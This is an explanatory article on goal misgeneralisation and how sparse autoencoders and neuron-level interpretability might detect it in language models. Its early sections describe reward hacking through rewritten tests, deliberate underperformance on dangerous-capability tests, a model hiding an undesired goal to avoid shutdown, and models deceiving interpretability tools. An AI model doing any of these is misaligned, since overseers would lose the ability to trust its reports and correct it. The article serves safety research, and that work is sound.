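# Sparse autoencoders as a tool for detecting goal misgeneralisation and other misalignment in language models

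## Goal misgeneralisation and why behaviour alone may not reveal it

A language model can pass every test and still have learned the wrong thing. One way this happens is goal misgeneralisation, in which the model keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for an aim that matched the intended one only in training. AI safety researchers hope to detect such problems with sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that activity as a short list of active units, and a person can often say what a given unit responds to.

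### Definition and examples

Suppose a designer wants a model to pursue goal A, and B is some other goal. Write $a_A(x)$ for the action that best serves A on input $x$, and $a_B(x)$ for the action that best serves B. The trouble starts when

$$a_A(x) = a_B(x) \text{ for every training input } x, \qquad a_A(x) \neq a_B(x) \text{ for some other } x.$$

Training scores only the model's behaviour. A model that pursues B therefore earns the same score as one that pursues A, and the designer cannot tell from the training record which has emerged. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same idea in terms of a network's weights, where two settings of the weights both do well on the training data but behave differently at test. Which setting training produces depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and the training algorithm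 to favour some solutions over others.

The definition also requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Provisionally, this means that a little prompting or further training would get it to do the task well. An agent that gets stuck in a corner has a capability failure instead, which calls for a different fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate estimate of reward. With a better world model, such an agent has fewer capability failures, but if its reward estimate is skewed, it also becomes better at reaching the wrong goal.

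The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player starts on the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had required the same moves in training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, though this fix depended on someone thinking to vary the coin's position.

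Shah and colleagues found an example in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j + o − 6*, asks the user for the two unknown values and then answers. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given *6 + 2*, which has no unknowns, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. All ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". This is a small example, and it involved no change to the model's weights. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports the same kind of failure arising from training. The correct option in its biased training set is always A, and the model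 learns to pursue that position rather than the correct answer.

### Why more testing may not settle it

Testing a model on inputs where the two goals call for different behaviour can show which one it learned. Langosco and colleagues detected their agent's misgeneralisation this way, but they had built the ambiguity themselves and knew which inputs to test. Countless other conditions stay fixed during training, and a change in any of them could separate two goals. Shah and colleagues' examples include cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war or a pandemic. Researchers are trying to make misgeneralisation more predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with over 100 different training pipelines and tested each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but a general-purpose assistant meets far more situations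 than that.

Even the right test can be hard to interpret, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any interest in coins.

A model with an undesired goal may also have a reason to behave well. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems that act identically in training. One does the task as its designers meant, while the other has an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. More tests of the same sort will not distinguish them. Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might let developers select models that give good outputs for good reasons.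 They also warn that such selection could produce a model that deceives the interpretability tools too.

### Other kinds of misalignment

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, exploits a faulty score, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation by how the agent scores on the reward. A reward hacker scores well, while a misgeneralising agent scores badly once the situation changes. In practice, it may be unclear which has happened. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. Or perhaps the raters, whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness first, would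 have rewarded that answer. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation. That seems fair, but in emergent misalignment the training data are themselves bad, and the broad bad behaviour need not add up to one goal.

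A planted hidden objective is one that researchers deliberately train into a model to see whether others can find it. For example, they might train a shopping assistant to secretly favour one brand. Strategic deception is misleading others to achieve some aim, as when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. That aim can have any origin, so a deceptive model may also be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

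Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to these problems very unevenly. They have studied emergent misalignment closely, and OpenAI's work on GPT-4o is a leading example. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on two variants of a language model, one tuned on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. *IR³* (2026), also on reward hacking, uses a sparse autoencoder to break a reconstructed reward function into readable parts. Auditing exercises often use models with planted objectives, and some have given the auditors sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes proposals to use sparse autoencoder features to watch for strategic deception before a model is released, and notes how hard it is to check that the features cover every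 worrying pattern.

Little interpretability work has examined goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. The best-studied example is another agent from Langosco and colleagues, which was trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner and often heads for that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies this network because it misgeneralises. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces the error to channels in the network's last convolutional layer that indicate which way to go. The directions they give lead to the cheese when it is in the usual corner, and often still lead to that corner when it is not. This work analyses the network's channels directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

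The closest studies that do use sparse autoencoders involve no competing goals to distinguish. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* examines an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man and finds interpretable features, such as one for running left along the bottom of the screen. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines robots that fail at a task. Most of the evidence on whether sparse autoencoders can expose a wrong goal therefore comes from related problems.

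### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads from a running vector and adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If a layer receives the vector $h_{\text{in}}$ for some token, it passes on

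$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n) + m.$$

Each of the $n$ terms $a_i$ comes from an attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier tokens, and $m$ comes from a block that processes each token separately. Because these contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove or add one and see what changes.

Much of the field works on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If $v$ is a unit vector representing "deception", then $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the concept is present at that token.

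A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to find such a direction. It learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation, so it can succeed on information that the model never uses. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model steering through a grid towards a goal square. They found that the model encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's, but non-linearly, so a linear probe may miss it.

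Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h + \alpha v$, and seeing how the output changes. This is a crude test of whether the direction causes a behaviour. OpenAI used it to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers, but at the strengths required, some answers were incoherent or broke off.

Ablation does the reverse. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, or sets it to its average, and checks how the model's behaviour changes. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter coding model write programs in several steps, and found 122 attention heads that carry the next step. When they blocked those heads from attending to the task, the model still wrote the step about as well as before. When they did the same to a broader set of 250 heads, its success fell sharply. Networks have other routes to the same output,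 so a component may be in use even if removing it does no harm.

All these methods need cases where somebody already knows the answer. A model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, provides such a case. Sen Sharma and colleagues borrowed one that had learned to give risky financial advice and became misaligned more broadly. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any network that the field agrees to study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies.) However, a flaw trained in on purpose may look different inside the model from one that arose unnoticed.

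### Three questions for internal evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a direction, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder, that seems to stand for a wrong goal. There are three things to ask about it:

1. Is the concept represented in the model at all?
2. Does it drive the behaviour?
3. Does it drive behaviour across situations, as a goal would?

The CoinRun agent shows that different parts of a network can suggest different goals. It has an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right, and the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times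 it got there.

A feature can also cause an action without representing a goal. Some feature may well have caused Gopher to ask its needless question, but it could have encoded only a habit of format. We expect a goal to bring about the same end by different means. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, Sen Sharma and colleagues turn this expectation into tests: the state should exist before the action begins, lead to new means in a new environment, and last until the task is done. They transplanted the internal encoding of a step from a Python program into a C++ program, where it triggered the same operation through different code in up to 96% of cases.

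That is good evidence that a language model can hold something goal-like, but in these coding tasks the prompt spelled out every step, and the model seems to keep rereading it. Changing what a set of attention heads read from the task description made the model switch to the other task's next step about 94% of the time. A misgeneralised goal comes from training and isn't written in the prompt, so it is unclear whether it would leave the same sort of trace.

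Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour and state explicitly that the model need not represent a goal internally. A model could go wrong through many small habits that together look like a goal, with no single feature for it. An auditor would learn very little from finding no "wrong goal" feature in such a model.

### Confirming a flaw and discovering one

Researchers can confirm a suspected flaw by collecting examples, training a probe and running the causal tests, but they have to look for unsuspected flaws without examples. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe finds only concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label. A sparse autoencoder trains without such labels, so its units might point to something that nobody had thought to look for. This is much of the reason for preferring it to a probe, even though a probe takes less compute.

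Real misgeneralisation can call for that kind of discovery. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took the wrong order, it kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. Nobody had designed the agent to fail in this way. A probe for "follows its partner" would have been easy to train once somebody had thought to test for that behaviour.

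Many experiments fall in between. OpenAI's researchers did not know which unit they would find in GPT-4o, but they knew that the models were misaligned and looked for units that had become more active. An auditor with a new model and no reason for suspicion cannot start from such a comparison.

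## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

The smallest parts of a language model that an auditor could try to read are its neurons. They belong to the block of each layer that processes every token separately, which researchers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neuron $j$ computes a number $s_j$ from the residual stream and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $u_j$ back to the stream, so the whole block contributes

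$$m = s_1 u_1 + s_2 u_2 + s_3 u_3 + \dots$$

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons did not seem to respond to one recognisable thing each. If they did, an auditor could go through the list of neurons and look for anything worrying.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Language models seem to have polysemantic neurons too. *DUNE* (2026) describes three in a small Gemma 3 model from Google. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to mathematical notation and everyday prose, and the third to passages on chemistry, biology and software.

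In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 from text that activated it, then predict from the explanation alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the predictions correlated well with the real activations (at 0.8 or more) for over 1,000 neurons, but the explanations failed for the vast majority. Other researchers changed the network instead, using the SoLU activation function, $x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that fewer respond at once. Many more neurons then had usable explanations, but the explanations got worse in later layers, and few models use SoLU.

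### The superposition hypothesis

Researchers usually explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. Suppose a network with two neurons stores two concepts along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition.

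The two neurons can also represent five concepts, with directions spaced 72° apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along the two neighbouring directions, and about −0.81 along the other two. A threshold of 0.5 removes the readings for the inactive concepts. However, two concepts that are active together can be mistaken for a third. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of "dog" and "heart" looking like "apple". If the "apple" direction lies between the other two, their sum points exactly along it. "Apple" then reads 0.62 while "dog" and "heart" read only 0.19 each, so only "apple" passes the threshold.

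Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. That seems plausible for language, since few passages discuss both Bengali grammar and torque wrenches. This sparsity also suggests a way to separate the concepts again. A sparse autoencoder searches for a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

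The encoder turns an activation $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, into a longer list $z$ of $N$ numbers, one for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a pattern that one latent looks for. The vector $b_e$ sets how strong a match must be before the latent becomes active, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

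$$\hat h = b_d + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_N v_N.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in activation space, and $b_d$ is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i,$$

averaged over a great many tokens. The language model itself does not change.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the latents' total strength, so training sets most latents to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for this sparsity. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild any activation perfectly without revealing anything new, by giving each of the $d$ numbers one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values. The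 directions $v_i$ also need a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

Nothing in the loss mentions concepts, so whether the latents match anything a person would recognise is a separate question.

### A worked example

Take an activation with two numbers and an autoencoder with three latents, whose directions are

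$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad v_3 = (-0.6, -0.8).$$

Suppose the three directions represent cooking, French and legal text, and the encoder uses the same directions, with $b_d = 0$ and a bias of −0.5 for each latent. When the model reads a recipe with a little French in it, the activation is $h = (2, 0.3)$.

1. Encode. The matches $h \cdot v_i$ are 2, 0.3 and −1.44. Adding the bias gives 1.5, −0.2 and −1.94.
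2. Apply the threshold. ReLU keeps only the positive number, so $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$.
3. Decode. The rebuilt activation is $\hat h = 1.5 \times (1, 0) = (1.5, 0)$.
4. Compute the error. The difference $h - \hat h$ is $(0.5, 0.3)$, and its squared length is $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.15, and the loss is 0.49.

Legal text would produce an activation such as $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which activates only the third latent. A researcher looking at the two original numbers separately would see both change for legal text and might call each polysemantic.

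The example also has two flaws. The trace of French is now part of the error, and the strength of cooking has fallen from 2 to 1.5.

### Variants and the problems they address

The loss of strength is a general effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose one latent matches the activation exactly, at strength $a$. Training then minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum is at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

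The penalty thus lowers the strength of even a plainly correct latent. It also gives researchers only indirect control over how many latents are active, so they must try several values of $\lambda$.

TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest matches on each token. In the example, without the bias, $K = 1$ gives $z = (2, 0, 0)$ and a squared error of 0.09. With $K = 2$, the French latent is also kept, at 0.3, and the error is zero. But a fixed $K$ gives a comma as many latents as a word in a dense legal argument. BatchTopK instead keeps the $K \times B$ largest matches across a batch of $B$ tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents and simple ones fewer. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the comparison across the batch, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

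JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training learns:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the match before the threshold is applied. A match that passes keeps its full strength, and the loss penalises the number of active latents rather than their total strength. With a threshold of 0.5, the recipe is again $(2, 0, 0)$. The threshold $\theta_i$ is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually has no effect, so ordinary gradients are no use for adjusting it. Researchers use approximate gradients instead.

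Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, address a problem that grows with the number of latents. A large autoencoder can lower its loss by replacing a general latent with many narrow ones, and the general concept may then have no latent of its own. The Matryoshka loss makes several nested sets of latents each rebuild the activation alone:

$$L = \sum_{n \in \{N_1 < N_2 < \dots\}} \lVert h - \hat h_{1:n} \rVert^2 + \text{a sparsity term},$$

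where $\hat h_{1:n}$ uses only the first $n$ latents. The earliest latents appear in every term, so they have to cover common, general patterns, and the later ones can specialise.

Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of the sparse autoencoder that reconstruct different targets. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Its latents therefore approximate the steps of the block's computation, which helps researchers trace how one feature leads to another. A crosscoder uses a single set of latents for several layers or for two models, and gives each latent a separate direction in each layer or model. This makes it useful for comparing a model before and after training.

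### Choices that matter for detection

Adam Karvonen released a fairly typical sparse autoencoder for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in May 2026. It is listed on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts sparse autoencoders and gives each latent its own page. The autoencoder reads the residual stream at layer 32, about halfway through the model, and uses BatchTopK and about 65,000 latents. Each of these choices affects what an auditor can find.

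Early layers mostly carry information about the words themselves, and the last layers are close to choosing the next token. Researchers who want to find abstract concepts therefore tend to study the middle layers. But an autoencoder at layer 32 cannot show anything that the model first computes at layer 50, so an auditor who doesn't know where a flaw would appear may need autoencoders at several layers.

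An autoencoder with more latents has room for rarer concepts. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a latent for it would lower the error on each of those tokens by $\Delta$, then the latent improves the average loss by only $p\Delta$. A latent for sabotage that occurs once in ten million tokens would therefore barely improve the loss, however much the sabotage matters to an auditor. A larger autoencoder can represent rarer concepts, but it takes more compute to train and gives the auditor more latents to search.

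Choosing how many latents can be active at once involves a similar compromise. If very few are allowed, faint signals end up in the error, as the trace of French did. If many are allowed, training puts less pressure on the autoencoder to separate concepts, and it is harder to say what each latent responds to.

The training text affects $p$ directly. An autoencoder trained mostly on web pages gets very few examples of a coding agent deciding whether to edit its tests. Training on a model tuned to cheat, as in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, avoids this problem, but only for a flaw that researchers already suspect. Auditors who don't have a specific flaw in mind can at least include conversations, reasoning and agents' records in the training text.

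### How latents get their labels

After training, a latent is only a number and a direction. To label it, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the latent is most active. They also look at what the latent does to the output. Multiplying its direction by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token, gives

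$$W_U v_i.$$

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the latent promotes most directly. The formula works best near the end of the model because it ignores effects that pass through later layers, which make up much of a latent's effect at earlier layers.

A language model usually writes a unit's label. In one example on Neuronpedia, the unit was most active on the token "extra", which was followed by "mile" in one passage. The unit also promoted "extra", "kep", "neighboring" and "spur". The labelling model identified service and volunteering as the subject of the passages, generated "extra mile service" as a candidate, and put "extra mile" first in its final list. It described "neighboring" as less clear. Such a label is a guess based on a few clues, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which clues it leaves out.

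A latent's label also depends on the text its examples come from. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gave latent 8970 of the Qwen3-32B autoencoder the one-word label "clamping". Neuronpedia took the examples for that latent's page from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, about two million tokens in total, from a public collection of text called the Pile. A latent that is active only in long tool-using sessions would have few or no good examples in such a sample.

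### From 512 neurons to whole families of models

The method became prominent in 2023 with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. The paper studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and the autoencoder it examined most closely had 4,096 latents. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature for "God" from this model and the excitement such findings caused.

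Larger models followed within a year. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* describes how Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with three autoencoders, the largest of which had about 34 million latents. OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Outsiders could not repeat either project because neither company had released its model's weights.

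Open models have made the method much easier to use. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, includes sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. By May 2026, Neuronpedia also listed autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Alibaba has its own suite, Qwen Scope. An auditor of one of these models can start without training an autoencoder, but has to accept the layers and training text that someone else chose.

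Some companies have moved away from the method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an interface for steering Llama 3 with sparse autoencoder features, but has since deprecated its demo and programming interface, according to a February 2026 note on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In October, a Goodfire researcher questioned whether the field had ever needed sparse autoencoders.

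### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the superposition hypothesis, now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in large models are readable and that researchers should study them directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's case rests partly on InceptionV1, whose last layer was so hard to interpret that researchers took it as a sign of superposition. He blames poor architecture and weak tools. He retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, neurons in smaller networks should each represent more unrelated things. He found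 that they represented broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape description is better than "cats and cars" because we can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new images. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

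His main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that many apparently unrelated meanings result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually acquires related uses. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy".

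These figures are much higher than the older ones. As Cammarata notes, a rater in *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, and the OpenAI project found 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Both the models and the standards differ. The OpenAI project scored how well an explanation predicted activations, while the new audit estimates how many jobs a pole has. Counting poles also raises the result, since a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two clean poles. A fairer comparison, though still with a changed standard, uses GPT-2 XL itself. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons.

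The main dispute is over how loosely "one job" may be defined. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all of which come from Italy. The example supports Cammarata, but it could also be used against him, because a determined person can find a common theme in almost any list after seeing it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

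We can test a description of a neuron by checking whether it predicts when the neuron will be active on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, report that neurons are predictable as well as sparse, and that they can be described concisely. They also compare neurons with random directions, which matters because a capable language model may produce a plausible description of almost anything.

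Other evidence comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This does not quite establish Cammarata's claim, since a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without ever adding both together.

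The strongest reply so far concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use a mixture of experts. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, inneratom-ai found that the share is about 18% under the same limit once the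 count includes a block that had been left untouched.

This makes reading a whole model neuron by neuron look harder than "already clean" suggests. It doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since a model could use 286,000 neurons that each do one clear job. The group plans to test the 90% figure in a separate labelling study.

### What it would mean for sparse autoencoders

If Cammarata is right, the original reason for training a sparse autoencoder largely disappears. An auditor could read the model's own neurons, without reconstruction error and without having to trust a second model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit, but it lists some practical advantages of using neurons. Researchers can remove the neurons they have named to test what those neurons do, and can repeat the reading at another checkpoint to compare.

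However, his claim is about neurons, while most sparse autoencoders read the residual stream, which sums so many contributions that it can be hard to interpret even if every neuron is clear. Sparse autoencoders also give shorter descriptions. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is roughly 4,600 per layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder typically describes a token at one layer with tens or hundreds of latents. This comparison favours the autoencoder, because it leaves part of the activation unexplained. Still, an auditor might want a sparse autoencoder as a summary even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be wrong.

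For a single behaviour, the list of neurons may be much shorter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how a model produces particular outputs and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Neurons have also done reasonably well in safety tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text without any further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Because neurons need no further training,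 they could replace sparse autoencoders in some of their current uses, particularly on models for which nobody has trained one.

Neither approach guarantees a single unit for "deception". In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata expects deceptive behaviour to consist of many smaller mechanisms and thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than picking out the parts that matter for safety. Nanda doubts that such a map would be complete. In his example, which Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, and labelling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan.

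## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out or distorts

Sparse autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct their input accurately with few active latents. As a result, a latent may be inactive even when its concept is present, and some concepts may have no latent.

### Reconstruction error

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder leaves out by replacing each activation $h$ at one layer with its reconstruction $\hat h$ and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with its 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They also cite a test on GPT-2 small, where reconstructions cut performance by 10% if the autoencoder had trained on text for the task and by 40% if it had trained on general text.

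An auditor who reads only the latents will miss whatever is in the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100 and includes a component of length 2 along a "deception" direction, at right angles to everything else. That component accounts for 4 of the 100. An autoencoder that captures 95% of the squared length could leave it out entirely, even though the model's later layers could still use it.

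Making the autoencoder larger reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

$$h - \hat h = Bh + r.$$

If an autoencoder merely lacked latents for some concepts, a matrix applied to $h$ should predict much of its error, because $h$ still contains the missing directions. A matrix predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The remainder, $r$, is more troubling because, in the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew with the number of active latents held fixed. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

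The remainder, $r$, seems to contain fewer concepts that a better autoencoder could pick up. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, the one for $r$ left slightly more of the variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the predictable part), and its latents were slightly harder to label. But both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so $r$ is not just harmless noise.

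Reconstruction errors may disturb a model's output more than their size would suggest. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B that explained 86.4% of the variance, but its reconstructions disturbed the model's output about three times as much as random errors of the same size. However, Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies of this effect in which it disappeared when the comparison used differences between real activations instead of random vectors. The effect may arise because random vectors point mostly in directions that the model ignores.

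The remedies so far have helped only in part:

- **A slower search for the best latents.** Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and used an optimisation procedure to choose the latents for each token. This cut the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left $r$ almost unchanged.
- **Extra terms for combinations of latents.** Claflin trained an autoencoder jointly with a component that models how latents combine. Reconstruction error fell by 41% and the disturbance to the output by about half. Nearly all of the second gain came from the component's linear part, so it is weak evidence for Claflin's view that the missing information lies in nonlinear combinations. The study also covered only one layer of one small model.
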